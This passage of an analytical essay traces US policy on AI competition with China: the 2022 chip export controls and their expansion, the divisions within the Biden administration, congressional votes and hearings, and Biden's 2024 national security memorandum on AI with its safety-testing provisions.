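BIS also restricted Americans' own work. US citizens, permanent residents and companies, and anyone located in the United States, now needed a licence to support the production of advanced chips in China, even with equipment that BIS did not otherwise control. An American engineer could no longer service a foreign machine in one of these factories without permission. Congress had given BIS this power to stop people helping with weapons such as nuclear explosives and missiles, and it had generally applied only when they knew what their work was for. BIS argued that in China they often could not know, because of "military-civil fusion", Beijing's policy of removing barriers between civilian industry and the armed forces. It therefore required a licence even when the chips' final use was unknown. A former Commerce official told The Wire China that the designers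 of the controls had "stretched the rubber band as far as it could go" with existing law.

The foreign direct product rule for chips did not stop China from buying Dutch and Japanese chipmaking machines, which the NSCAI had wanted to restrict through a joint policy. Both governments were reluctant to impose controls. Alan Estevez, the head of BIS, said the United States acted first as "a down payment" to prove that it was willing to bear some of the cost. By the end of January 2023, the Netherlands and Japan had agreed to follow, but their rules remained looser than the American ones.

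### The rules grow

BIS rewrote the chip rules on 17 October 2023. It replaced the interconnect test with criteria covering a chip's total performance, its performance relative to its size, and whether its maker had designed or marketed it for data centres. Fortune (2023) presented the change as an attempt to end Nvidia's trade in modified chips. BIS blocked the A800 and the more powerful H800, and extended the restrictions to the overseas facilities of companies headquartered in China. Nvidia then sold China another chip, the H20. The Biden administration never blocked it, which McGuire has called an oversight.

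In December 2024 BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that feeds data to an AI processor. It also extended the foreign direct product rule to advanced chipmaking machines made anywhere in the world, but exempted Japan and the Netherlands. The following month, days before Biden left office, BIS issued the "AI diffusion" rule, a licensing system for AI chips that covered nearly the whole world. Officials feared that China was getting chips through countries such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. One former official described the aim to the Carnegie Endowment as "a nonproliferation regime for supercomputers". Nvidia called the rule a "regulatory morass" of more than 200 pages.

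In a little over two years, BIS went from restricting a few chips bound for one country to running a system for deciding where in the world anyone could build a large AI data centre. The goal of the largest possible lead helps explain that growth. If enough older chips can narrow the lead, so can chips in a third country that a Chinese company can rent or resell, and each route that BIS closed made the remaining routes more valuable. Thea Kendler later gave The Wire China a more modest explanation, that officials had done their best with the information they had and that the information kept changing.

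### Weapons, or an AI turning point?

BIS's published reasons were mostly military. It wrote that China was using advanced chips and supercomputers to design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, speed up battlefield decisions, and watch its own citizens. It supported some of these claims with specific cases, such as its 2015 accusation that China's National University of Defense Technology had used American processors in two supercomputers that officials believed served nuclear weapons work. Its statements about military AI were more general, although it cited China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030.

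Former officials have since told the Carnegie Endowment that technology restrictions were essential if America was to win the race to AGI. The technology staff at the National Security Council believed that AI would improve exponentially as companies used more computing power, so a small early restriction would have large effects later. Several of these staff had come from the NSCAI or Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, where they had already studied how to restrict chips.

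McGuire similarly said that in 2021 and 2022 the administration had a theory that the "scaling laws" would hold, meaning that AI models would keep improving as developers added computing power and data. On that theory, a system that could think as well as a person might be close, and chips were the obvious place to intervene because America and its allies controlled the supply. BIS issued the rules almost eight weeks before the release of ChatGPT, when few people outside the AI companies thought this way.

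Officials who tell this story today know that the bet on scaling turned out well, and they have a reason to remember being more certain than they were. The Carnegie study warns of possible "self-aggrandizements" by the people it interviewed. McGuire, who is more careful than most, said that some colleagues were completely convinced scaling would work, while he thought it was only a strong possibility.

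The rule's technical thresholds make the later accounts more believable. BIS defined a supercomputer by how fast it computes with 64-bit and 32-bit numbers, the long, precise kind scientists use to simulate explosions. But it illustrated the threshold for individual chips with 16-bit and 8-bit numbers, which are too imprecise for much of that work and are the usual choice for AI. BIS would have had little reason to use these shorter numbers if it had been worried only about weapons simulations.

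The two sets of reasons overlap, since an army would want very capable AI for the purposes BIS listed. McGuire himself mentioned logistics, battlefield decisions and cyberattacks. But the reasons lead to different policies. Someone worried about missile design need only try to keep chips away from laboratories that design missiles, while someone who expects a general-purpose machine intelligence has to worry about every large collection of chips in China, including one owned by a shopping company. Military-civil fusion connected the two arguments in public by giving BIS a military reason to restrict civilian buyers.

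Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's 2025 AI plan, does not believe the military argument. He told The Wire China that it was "a nice lie people in DC have told themselves" and that the real contest was economic. He joined the government long after officials wrote the controls, so his remark is better evidence of how his own side saw the policy than of why those officials adopted it.

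McGuire also argued to colleagues who doubted the theory that the controls were worthwhile "no matter what". If AI became very powerful, denying China chips would matter enormously, and if it did not, America would have lost little. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026) disputes that America would lose little, arguing that without a breakthrough in prospect, strict controls may achieve little while shutting American suppliers out of the world's largest chip market. Brookings was wrong that AI progress had reached a plateau, but its point about cost does not depend on that. The controls did have a real cost. Nvidia's revenue in China nearly tripled between 2022 and 2024 despite them, but China's share of its total sales fell from 21% to 13%.

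### The White House against Commerce

The bet divided the administration. The National Security Council, the Pentagon, the State Department and the Energy Department wanted firm controls, according to the Carnegie Endowment. The Commerce Department, the trade representative's office and above all the Treasury had doubts about how far to go. The staff had a first plan ready by late 2021, but the disagreement helped delay it for most of a year.

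Treasury officials distrusted China as much as their colleagues did, but they thought it would catch up regardless, and that America would have more leverage if Chinese companies kept depending on American technology. Cutting those companies off, they thought, would push Beijing to build its own industry, and the United States could end up with less influence over an equally capable rival.

Officials at the National Security Council answered that Beijing was already trying to replace American suppliers, so the dependence would not last. They also doubted that China could replace those suppliers quickly. It lacked the expertise to build the most advanced chipmaking machines, which relied on American technology. The controls on equipment were important to the plan because a ban on chips alone would have given Chinese factories a protected market and left them free to buy the tools to supply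 it.

Biden sided with the security officials but told them to "use a scalpel" on the controls, former officials told The Wire China. On economic and technological competition with China in general, his instruction was "Go for the jugular". In August 2022 House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, and China responded by firing missiles into the waters around the island. Officials said these events made the controls easier to issue but did not cause them. Later that month the US government privately told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the A100 and the newer H100 to China. Officials wanted to act before Chinese companies could get H100s.

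The dispute resumed in 2023, when officials spent months debating where to set the new threshold. Commerce, under Secretary Gina Raimondo, proposed letting Nvidia sell China a chip that one participant described to The Wire China as "basically equivalent" to the A800. The White House and the other three agencies involved rejected the idea.

In December 2024 Raimondo said that "trying to hold China back is a fool's errand", but her record was more mixed. Her department issued new limits on memory chips and chipmaking machines that same month. She had supported other parts of the 2023 tightening, and one person familiar with the talks recalled that she was ready to threaten allied governments that would not go along. She had also argued since 2022 that competing with China depended first of all on a stronger American economy, and she led the administration's work on the CHIPS Act, which subsidised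 chip factories at home. Estevez described Commerce's job as "impediment over here and run faster over there".

Raimondo seems to have held roughly the view that slowing China was worthwhile but unlikely to decide the contest. That view is hard to reconcile with Sullivan's goal of the largest possible lead, because a department with that goal would not have proposed selling China a chip close to the A800.

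### Did the controls make the race real?

Analysts immediately saw the rules as a turning point. CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* called them "a genuine landmark in U.S.-China relations", and an unnamed observer quoted in The Wire China called them "an act of war". By June 2023, journalists were describing the controls as a move in a race, as in Axios' *How the U.S. is trying to stay ahead of China* (2023), although neither Sullivan nor BIS had presented them that way the previous autumn.

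Critics argue that Washington helped create the contest it feared. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes how an early concern that anyone might misuse AI became, in 2021 and 2022, a concern that China would reach AGI first, and then a policy of slowing China down. A government targeted by such a policy has good reason to conclude that it must make its own chips and that its rival considers AI decisive. The Treasury's warning was a version of the same argument. China responded over the following years by restricting American access to a growing list of critical minerals and rare earths, and each side's measures gave the other a reason to impose more.

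However, Beijing was seeking self-sufficiency in chips before the October 2022 controls. China's cabinet had complained in its 2017 AI plan that the country lacked high-end chips. Trump's officials then restricted sales to Huawei and to SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, and pressed the Dutch to withhold their most advanced chipmaking machines. Any Chinese planner would have concluded from this that American supplies were unreliable. Tarun Chhabra, whom several former officials describe as a key architect of the controls, went further and said that America was only "pushing back" in a technology war that China had waged for decades. His account is partisan, but he is right that China's pursuit of self-sufficiency in chips came before the controls.

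The criticism is stronger on how hard Beijing tried to develop its own chips. A company that can still buy good foreign chips has little reason to accept worse ones from a local supplier, whatever its government wants. The controls cut Chinese companies off from the most advanced foreign chips, which gave Chinese chipmakers customers they would otherwise have had to win. But a country cut off from an important industrial product will try to make it whether or not it expects machines to match human intelligence. A Chinese drive for better chips is therefore weak evidence that Beijing had joined a race to AGI or accepted Washington's idea of what the chips were for.

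Sullivan has answered critics by arguing that the policy was narrow. He called it a "small yard, high fence", meaning strong protection around a small number of technologies. Kendler likewise told exporters that BIS had written the rules "narrowly", to affect as little ordinary trade as possible. In his 2025 interview with Schneider, Sullivan said officials had considered possible Chinese retaliation beforehand and deliberately avoided a "total technology blockade". He contrasted this with Trump's 145% tariffs that year, which drew a much more drastic reaction from China.

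There is good evidence for his claim. China could still buy older chips and the machines to make them. The Biden administration negotiated with the Dutch and Japanese instead of trying to coerce them, and Sullivan admits that China obtained more equipment as a result. Chinese companies could even rent the banned chips from American cloud providers. McGuire said that as late as 2026, DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, could legally have trained its next model entirely on Microsoft's or Amazon's computers. A government determined to have the largest possible lead, whatever the consequences, would not have allowed that.

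But even a "small yard" of restricted products can include the most important one. Advanced chips are used in research, medicine and commerce as well as weapons, and if the officials were right about AI, they would soon be used in nearly everything. Being free to buy other products was therefore little comfort to Beijing. The yard also didn't stay the same size. One former senior official told the Carnegie Endowment that the phrase meant "too many things to too many people, even within the administration", and Sullivan conceded that the yard might have been smaller.

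The two slogans also conflicted. "Small yard" implied that the controls would stay limited, while "as large of a lead as possible" gave officials a reason to expand them. Chinese leaders had to judge American intentions by both, and by January 2025 they had watched the controls expand for more than two years. Supporters of the controls had become more open about their purpose by then. When the diffusion rule came out, Gregory Allen, a CSIS analyst who backed it, told TIME that AGI was why it mattered "that the United States gets there before China".

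## How far did the two parties in Congress agree?

Biden's officials issued the October 2022 chip controls without a vote in Congress, so the controls are weak evidence of what its members thought. Members voted on two other responses to China within six months of each other. The CHIPS and Science Act subsidised chip factories and scientific research, and a House resolution created a committee to study competition with the Chinese Communist Party. Supporters called both bipartisan, though most Republicans voted against the act and all the votes against the committee came from Democrats.

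| Vote | Democrats for | Democrats against | Republicans for | Republicans against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHIPS and Science Act, Senate, 27 July 2022 | 47 | 1 | 17 | 32 |
| CHIPS and Science Act, House, 28 July 2022 | 219 | 0 | 24 | 187 |
| House Select Committee, 10 January 2023 | 146 | 65 | 219 | 0 |

The Senate figures for Democrats include the independents who caucus with them. One House Democrat, Sara Jacobs of California, voted "present" on the CHIPS and Science Act.

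### Subsidies for chips

The act provided $54 billion in grants, mostly for chips, and $24 billion in tax credits for new chip factories. It also authorised large sums for research, though Congress would still have to approve that money in later budgets.

Chuck Schumer, the Senate's Democratic leader, and Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, started work on an early version of the CHIPS Act in 2019. According to the Congressional Record's *CHIPS Act of 2022* (2022), Schumer told the Senate that if America didn't get there first, its rivals, chiefly the Chinese Communist Party, would probably "reshape the world in their authoritarian image". Young said China's government was "planning on winning the AI race, winning future wars, and winning the future", and was well on its way. He considered export controls and investment screening important but "no longer enough", and wanted to "go on the offensive".

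Roger Wicker, a Mississippi Republican, told senators there was "no more important competition than the one for technological supremacy" with China. He then read endorsements of the bill from three senior officials from Trump's first administration. One was Robert Lighthizer, Trump's trade representative, who had called the competition "existential" and said that chips and technology would decide who won. So in the summer of 2022, senators from both parties and some of Trump's former officials were already describing the competition with China as one that a single country would win.

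Supporters had other reasons to want the bill. Maria Cantwell, the Washington Democrat who led the negotiations, talked mostly about jobs and prices. She said chip shortages had cost the economy $240 billion in the previous year and helped push up the price of used cars by more than 40%. Young mentioned a General Motors plant in his state that had stopped work twice that year for lack of chips. The act also reserved a fifth of the National Science Foundation's authorised funds for states and territories that usually win little research money. That was a sensible way to spread opportunity and win votes, but a Congress that cared only about speed would have given the money to the strongest laboratories.

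House Republican leaders told their members to vote no on the chips and science bill. Roll Call's *‘Chips and science’ bill on way to Biden’s desk* (2022) describes a notice in which they argued that the industry did not need "additional government handouts" and that new factories would take years to relieve the shortage. They also objected to a separate tax and spending deal that Senate Democrats had announced hours earlier. According to the Congressional Record's *Providing for Consideration of Senate Amendment to House Amendment to Senate Amendment* (2022), Guy Reschenthaler of Pennsylvania agreed that chips were important but thought lower taxes and lighter regulation would do more for research.

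Some opponents used China as an argument against the bill. Kevin Brady of Texas, the senior Republican on the House tax committee, said the bill ceded ground to China in other industries by favouring one. In the Senate, Marco Rubio of Florida had originally supported subsidies for chipmakers but wanted checks on whether recipients could protect themselves against foreign governments. He said in the Washington Free Beacon's *Schumer Strips Anti-China Security Provision From Major Semiconductor Bill* that without real safeguards, the bill should be called "the China Investment Bill".

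Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, was the only member of the Democratic caucus to vote no, as Roll Call's *Semiconductor, science bill passes Senate, heads to House* (2022) reported. He wanted to rebuild the American chip industry but called the bill a "blank check" for profitable companies, which had spent nearly $250 billion in a decade buying back their own shares. He also complained that it would not force Intel to give up its stakes in Chinese chip companies, an objection close to Rubio's.

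The vote therefore understates how many members saw China as a threat. It better measures support for funding subsidies, which only about one House Republican in nine backed. Even that share depended on party bargaining. A broader version of the bill had passed the Senate by 68 to 32 in June 2021, when Schumer (2021), in *U.S. Competition and Innovation Act*, praised it as a way to outcompete the Chinese Communist Party. In February 2022, only one Republican voted for the House's version, which included climate and trade provisions that Republicans called partisan.

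### A committee on the Chinese Communist Party

When Republicans took control of the House in January 2023, one of their first acts was to create a select committee on America's strategic competition with the Chinese Communist Party. It could have up to 16 members, no more than seven of them chosen in consultation with the Democrats. The committee could hold hearings and make recommendations on China's economic, technological and military progress, but could not take up bills.

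Kevin McCarthy, the new Speaker, opened his case for the committee with the fear that "we fall behind Communist China", according to the Congressional Record's *Select Committee on the Strategic Competition Between the United States* (2023). He said both parties agreed that "the era of trusting Communist China is over". Mike Gallagher, the Wisconsin Republican he had picked as chair, thought China was an even greater test for American diplomacy than the Soviet Union had been. Andy Barr, a Kentucky Republican, wanted the committee to help the United States "prevail in this competition".

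The Democrats who supported the committee had different aims. Ami Bera of California admired how Cold War strategy had survived changes of president, but didn't want to say that the country was in a new cold war. Ro Khanna, also from California, hoped the committee could reduce tensions by rebalancing trade, and argued that lost factory jobs had fuelled both the rivalry and anti-Asian hatred. Jim McGovern of Massachusetts voted yes, but warned against a "military-first" response and said that looking only at China made little analytical sense when America faced challenges from many regions.

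No speaker in the House debate on creating a select committee on China mentioned AI. Members talked about stolen intellectual property, medicines, farmland, fentanyl, TikTok and the persecution of the Uyghurs. The Hill's *House easily passes resolution to create bipartisan China select committee* rightly called the support overwhelming, but the vote is evidence only that most members of both parties thought China a serious rival. It was also an easy vote, because the committee could not legislate. Paying for factories had drawn much less agreement in the House.

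### The Senate roadmap and the House task force

Schumer spent much of 2023 trying to educate senators about AI, working with Young, New Mexico Democrat Martin Heinrich and South Dakota Republican Mike Rounds. Roll Call's *Schumer proposes $32 billion annual spending under AI road map* (2024) describes the nine private forums they held, where senators heard from civil rights leaders and the heads of Tesla, OpenAI and Google's parent company. On 15 May 2024 the four senators published *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence*, a 31-page list of proposals for committees to consider.

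The Senate AI Working Group took its main spending figure from the NSCAI, which in 2021 had set a target of at least $32 billion a year for AI outside defence. The commission chose that figure before ChatGPT existed, and the senators kept it unchanged, asking Congress to reach it "as soon as possible". As AIP noted, they suggested starting with "emergency" appropriations, a method Schumer had already used for chips.

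FedScoop reported that the senators also wanted Congress to fully fund programmes it had authorised in the CHIPS and Science Act, particularly those related to AI. Rounds had voted against that act in 2022, but now he was asking colleagues to spend more on it. Two years after senators had warned of losing the century to China, Congress still had not supplied all the research money it had promised.

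Rounds justified the new spending partly by saying that China "now spends probably about 10 times more than we do on AI development" (Lincoln Daily News, *US senators unveil AI policy roadmap, seek government funding boost*). Business Insider reported this as a comparison of government spending. Such a comparison leaves out private companies, which do most of the AI spending in the United States, so it is weak evidence that America was falling behind. Rounds also had hopes for AI unrelated to China, telling Fortune (2024) that it could help cure some cancers.

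At the same press conference, Schumer, the most senior Democrat in Congress, said the money would "cement America's dominance in AI", eight months before Trump made "dominance" the official goal. He did not mean that rules should give way to speed. His *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks on the Release of the Roadmap* presented the roadmap as a plan for "guardrails" as well as investment. But IAPP's *U.S. Senate AI working group releases roadmap* found few explicit guardrails in it. The senators mostly asked committees to study how existing laws applied to AI, but also recommended some new transparency requirements and a federal privacy law.

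In the House, Speaker Mike Johnson and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, appointed 12 members from each party to a task force on AI in February 2024. Two Californians, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Ted Lieu, led it. Its report that December contained 66 findings and 89 recommendations. The members wanted America to keep leading the world in responsible AI innovation, but they advised Congress to legislate step by step and let existing regulators handle AI in their own industries. Both parties could accept that pace, though people who believed that coming second would be fatal would probably have wanted Congress to move faster.

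### What senators said at the AI hearings

*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) is the most detailed source on how members of Congress talked about AI when questioning witnesses. It covers six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with 15 hours of testimony from 21 witnesses. Three hearings dealt with AI rules in general, and the others with journalism, election deepfakes, and the views of former AI company insiders.

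Leach first sorted the witnesses by the interests they represented, such as the technology industry, universities or the media. Leach then grouped statements by theme and wrote memos on the shared beliefs that seemed to lie behind them. Three beliefs stood out: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that nobody can stop it, and what Leach calls "AI nationalism".

AI nationalism, in this sense, is the belief that American AI companies do necessary work for the country by building technology that promotes its interests and values. This is broader than the race framing. One of Leach's examples is Rijul Gupta, who ran a deepfake-detection company and urged senators not to copy China's state-driven style of regulation. Someone could agree with him without thinking there was a race to win. William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, came closer to the race framing when he asked senators to weigh security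 and misuse against "preserving the U.S. lead".

According to Leach, industry witnesses set out these ideas and senators then took them up. Leach's examples are three Democrats. Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota spoke of an "American way of putting things in place". Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut, who chaired the hearings, called AI "a form of expression", though he did not mention China in that passage. Chris Coons of Delaware worried that China was building AI to reinforce the values of its Communist Party, and asked how the United States could promote AI that strengthened "open markets, open societies, and democracy". His question was about what kind of AI to build, and he said nothing in that passage about building it faster.

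The quotations do not support Leach's order of events. Leach places Dally's remark at the first hearing, in May 2023, but the witness list in Hendrix (2023), in *Transcript*, has only Sam Altman of OpenAI, Christina Montgomery of IBM and the academic Gary Marcus. Dally testified at the third hearing, as Leach's own appendix confirms, and Gupta at the fifth. Coons spoke at the first. Leach also quotes Altman and Montgomery from that hearing, but on the danger of rules that hinder innovation, not on China. Young had warned the Senate about China "winning the AI race" ten months before that hearing.

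Industry may still have influenced senators outside the hearing room, since technology executives had helped write the NSCAI's report. But a study of transcripts cannot show what caused a senator to hold a view. Leach's study also does not count how often each theme appeared, so it cannot show how common the race framing was. It cannot compare the parties either, because every senator it quotes is a Democrat.

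### Export controls and guardrails

Republicans usually wanted tougher restrictions on China than Democrats were willing to enact. In 2022 Michael McCaul of Texas, the senior Republican on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, was on the committee trying to merge the House and Senate competition bills. He asked for chip subsidies along with strong export controls and action on American investment in China, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *McCaul Promotes CHIPS Funding, Stronger Export Controls at Counter China Bill Conference*. Young said the investment provisions were among the hardest to negotiate, and negotiators left them out of the final act. Barr later proposed sanctions on Chinese military and surveillance companies.

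The two parties disagreed about how much to restrict China. The Biden administration issued the October 2022 export controls less than three months after Congress passed the CHIPS Act, and they went well beyond any restrictions Trump had imposed on the chip trade.

The parties differed more clearly over regulating AI at home. Republicans more often warned that regulation would make the United States lose its lead. In their July 2024 platform, they promised to repeal Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which they said hindered innovation. The order required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. Many Democrats thought rules would help. When Schumer launched his AI effort in June 2023, he argued that development would slow if people did not believe AI was safe. The NSCAI had similarly warned that haste could undermine public confidence in AI.

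Blumenthal combined the two concerns differently: he accepted the speed of AI development as a fact and wanted rules because of it. He told one hearing that a pause was not going to happen because companies were in a "gold rush", but complained that this rush had hardly any law enforcers.

Josh Hawley of Missouri, Blumenthal's Republican partner on the subcommittee, does not fit the usual party division, because he was hawkish about China and also wanted strict rules for American companies. He questioned Altman about elections and corporate liability at the first hearing, according to his office's *Hawley Co-Chairs A.I. Judiciary Subcommittee Hearing, Raises Concerns about Election Integrity* (2023). That September he and Blumenthal proposed licences for advanced AI models, legal liability for harm, and limits on exporting AI technology to China.

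### Did anyone reject the race?

The 65 Democrats who voted against the Select Committee came closest to breaking with the bipartisan position on China. Hank Johnson of Georgia feared the committee would become a platform for anti-Asian hate and said existing committees could do the work. Mark Takano of California did not want it filled with "anti-China hawks yearning to isolate China through military might". Ayanna Pressley of Massachusetts called it a "sham effort". She and other progressives said America could meet its competitive goals without "a new Cold War", according to Mediaite's *Ayanna Pressley Claims Committee on China That Majority of Democrats Backed Fuels*.

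Judy Chu of California, who chaired the Congressional Asian Pacific American Caucus (CAPAC), had a historical reason for concern. During the trade rivalry with Japan in the 1980s, two men in Detroit who blamed Asians for lost car jobs beat Vincent Chin to death. According to CAPAC (2023), the caucus stayed neutral on the resolution and recognised "legitimate concerns" about China's government.

These members rejected a hostile style of competition, and some doubted that Republicans could conduct any other kind, but they did not deny that the United States was competing with China. Takano spoke of "intensifying great power competition" and wanted America to "outrival China" through alliances and a strong society at home. No member argued in either the Senate's CHIPS debate or the House's debate on the committee that the United States did not need to compete with China in technology.

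## What did Biden's October 2024 memorandum mean by US leadership?

On 24 October 2024, twelve days before the presidential election, President Biden signed a national security memorandum on AI. He had told his staff to prepare it a year earlier, in his executive order on AI. The NSCAI could only advise, but Biden used the memorandum to give orders to much of his cabinet and the heads of the main intelligence agencies.

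In the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), "leadership" covers building the best AI, using it well for national security, and shaping the rules that other countries follow. A country can try to beat its rivals at building or using AI, but it can set international rules only if other countries agree to them.

### Three objectives and a test of success

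Biden gave the government three objectives. The United States had to "lead the world's development of safe, secure, and trustworthy AI". Its agencies had to "harness powerful AI, with appropriate safeguards", for national security. The country also had to work with allies on an international framework that would manage the risks of AI and respect human rights.

He then wrote that the country should measure its success "not only by the preeminence of United States technology and innovation", but also by its leadership in developing global norms and in institutions rooted in international law. The second measure implies a goal beyond finishing first. But Biden didn't explain how to judge whether American norms were succeeding, and his orders on international rules fill little more than one of the official text's 21 pages.

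### "Losing ground"

Biden warned that the government risked "losing ground to strategic competitors" if it did not act "with responsible speed" both to use AI for national security and to make sure that American AI was safe. In his account, then, the United States could fall behind by neglecting safety as well as by being slow to use AI.

Biden wrote that the United States had enjoyed a "head start" but that its competitors were "working hard to catch up" and might soon spend more on research than American developers could match without government help. He thought the country had to keep designing the most sophisticated AI chips and building the most advanced computing centres to "retain its lead". He gave no public figures for the competitors' spending.

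His main orders for protecting the lead were these:

| Subject | Order | Who had to carry it out | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talent | Study the market for AI specialists at home and abroad | Chair of the Council of Economic Advisers | 180 days |
| Talent | Explore faster visa processing for people who work with sensitive technologies | National security adviser | 90 days |
| Chips, capital and computing | Assess what gives American AI companies their advantage and what threatens it | Director of the National Economic Council | 180 days |
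| Power | Coordinate efforts to speed up permits for data centres, clean power and transmission lines | White House chief of staff | None |
| Espionage | Recommend changes to intelligence priorities to help agencies spot threats to American AI | National Security Council staff and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence | 90 days |
| Supply chains | List the likeliest ways for foreign actors to disrupt them | Office of the Director of National Intelligence | 180 days |

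Biden called the entry of skilled foreigners a national security priority. Congress had never passed the NSCAI's green card proposals, so he relied on visa procedures that his departments controlled. In CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2024), a set of comments on the memorandum, Constanza Vidal Bustamante noted that he mentioned training Americans only briefly. She expected the imbalance to draw opposition from both parties.

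Biden had even less power to act alone on electricity. Sullivan said the country would risk falling behind unless it added "tens or even hundreds of gigawatts" of clean power within a few years. Total US generating capacity at the time was about 1,250 gigawatts, according to CSIS's *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*. CSIS read the word "coordinate" in the order on permits as a tacit admission that Congress and the states held most of the relevant authority.

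The orders on espionage dealt with a weakness in the chip controls. A rival that steals a finished model doesn't need the thousands of chips that trained it. Biden told agencies to protect "critical technical artifacts", a category that includes a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. He also told the committee that reviews foreign investment to consider whether a deal would give a foreigner access to such secrets.

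Almost none of this was due while Biden was president. The 90-day deadlines fell on 22 January 2025, two days after he left office. The only two orders with earlier deadlines were to set up groups of officials.

### The missing words

In the unclassified text, Biden wrote of "competitors", "adversaries" and "foreign states". The text does not contain the words "China" or "race", or "PRC", the usual official abbreviation for the People's Republic of China. Trump's 2019 order was just as indirect.

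The omission shows that Biden chose not to present his public orders as a contest with one named country, but it's poor evidence that he had a country other than China in mind. "Head start" and "catch up" are racing terms, and very few countries could have outspent American AI developers. He also attached a classified annex that deals partly with countering adversaries' use of AI. It may discuss China at length, but nobody without a security clearance can check.

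In the White House's *Background Press Call on the U.S. Approach* (2024), held the evening before the memorandum's release, a senior official brought up China without being asked, warning of "strategic surprise by our rivals, such as China". Another official said that the annex "primarily addresses adversary threats" and that the United States "must out-compete our adversaries".

About three of the memorandum's 21 pages deal with talent, computing power and espionage, while between four and five deal with testing AI for safety and roughly three more with rules for the government's own use of it. CSIS concluded that most of the document is about how the United States intends to outcompete China, but that is accurate only if testing and rules count as ways of competing, which is how Sullivan defended them. Hanna Dohmen of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology gave a better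 description in comments the center published. She thought the memorandum was largely about how the government would adopt AI, and that competition with China "looms large as a backdrop".

CSIS argues that Biden's memorandum gave allies a fuller justification for the October 2022 chip controls by officially stating that the most advanced general-purpose AI could transform national security. Some allies had thought BIS's military justification was an incomplete reason for reversing 25 years of trade policy.

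### Safety as part of the lead

Biden gave much of the safety work to the AI Safety Institute, a small body inside the Commerce Department's standards agency. He made it the government's main contact for AI developers and gave it 180 days to test at least two frontier models before their release, if the companies agreed. He defined a frontier model as a general-purpose AI system near the cutting edge of performance. The institute had to check whether a model could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological or chemical weapons, act maliciously on its own, or automate the development of other models with these abilities. The National Security Agency and the Energy Department were to develop classified tests for cyber and nuclear dangers.

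The memorandum gave the institute no power to stop a release. If it found that a model could seriously harm public safety, it was to tell the developer and recommend changes. When a reporter asked whether the administration wanted to turn companies' voluntary promises into law, an official replied that it was still working with Congress on various proposals. The institute was also short of money and staff, as Colin Shea-Blymyer of CSET pointed out, though Biden had just given it full or partial responsibility for eight tasks due within a year.

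Biden was stricter with his own agencies. A companion framework barred them from certain uses of AI, such as unlawfully suppressing free speech, and required safeguards for other "high-impact" uses. But an agency's chief AI officer could waive the safeguards if they would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer then had to tell the agency's leaders immediately and the national security adviser within three days.

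### Sullivan names China

Sullivan presented the memorandum the same day to military officers and officials at the National Defense University in Washington, and was much more direct than Biden had been. He described American companies going "head-to-head" with Chinese ones such as Huawei, and accused Beijing of using AI to repress its own people and spread misinformation. He also complained that Congress still had not funded the science part of the CHIPS and Science Act, while China was raising its science and technology budget by 10% a year.

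He told them that without faster action, "we risk squandering our hard-earned lead". He worried less about China building better AI than about its military and intelligence agencies using AI sooner, and compared the danger to a game that the stronger team loses by staying on the bench. He ended by promising that "together, we will win the competition for the 21st century".

Paul Scharre of CNAS put rough numbers on this worry. If the best American laboratories were 18 to 24 months ahead of their Chinese competitors, but the Pentagon was five to ten years behind private companies in adopting AI, he wrote, the American lead "doesn't amount to much". His comparison leaves out how slowly the Chinese army might adopt AI, but it explains why the US government was in such a hurry even though it was sure of its lead.

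Sullivan's case for hurrying did not depend on AGI. He said some experts expected AI to keep improving exponentially, perhaps with enormous effects within the decade, while others thought it had reached a plateau or soon would. He wanted a policy that would work in either case, and faster adoption made sense in both.

### Do safety rules make agencies faster?

Sullivan argued that safety would "enable us to move faster, not slow us down". He said people are slow to try a system when they aren't sure it is reliable, so testing and clear rules should speed up adoption. He compared AI to the early railways, where safety standards had allowed trains to run faster.

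CSIS gave another reason to believe him: officials in a large bureaucracy worry about breaking rules they have never heard of, and doing nothing is safest for their careers. A written rule helps an intelligence analyst who wants to summarise reports with a chatbot but doesn't know whether it's allowed. Even Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, a critic who wanted the government to be more competitive, agreed that such rules should help. In *National Security Reminds Policymakers What Is at Stake for the United States*, he called them "a reasonable and responsible step".

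But the administration offered little evidence. An official told reporters that agencies had experimented less when the rules were unclear, but gave no example. Agencies also faced other obstacles. Emelia Probasco of CSET blamed the slow process for licensing commercial AI services, and CSIS noted that agencies had struggled for years to reform their hiring and contracting. Sullivan said in a 2025 interview (The Cognitive Revolution, *Jake Sullivan on Navigating AI Uncertainty and Managing Competition with China*) that cultural and bureaucratic obstacles remained. He admitted that he had used AI tools much less as national security adviser than he did afterwards, partly because government is slow to adopt new technology and partly for legal reasons.

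Some rules are also meant to slow people down. The framework forbids agencies to remove humans from actions critical to the president's decisions on using nuclear weapons, a ban that would be hard to justify as a way to decide faster. It also lets agencies seek waivers from other safeguards, which they wouldn't need if those safeguards always sped up their work.

Sullivan's argument is weakest for companies that develop AI. A company that waits for government testers before releasing a model loses time, even if its customers trust the product more afterwards. Biden avoided that conflict by making the tests voluntary. Sullivan's reasoning works for many of the rules on how agencies use AI, but it doesn't show that safety and speed go together in general. It also gives officials a reason to drop any safeguard they think is slowing America down. However, one of Sullivan's colleagues told reporters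 that responsible use was important "not just for its own sake", which implies that it had some value apart from speed.

### Too much rivalry or too much caution?

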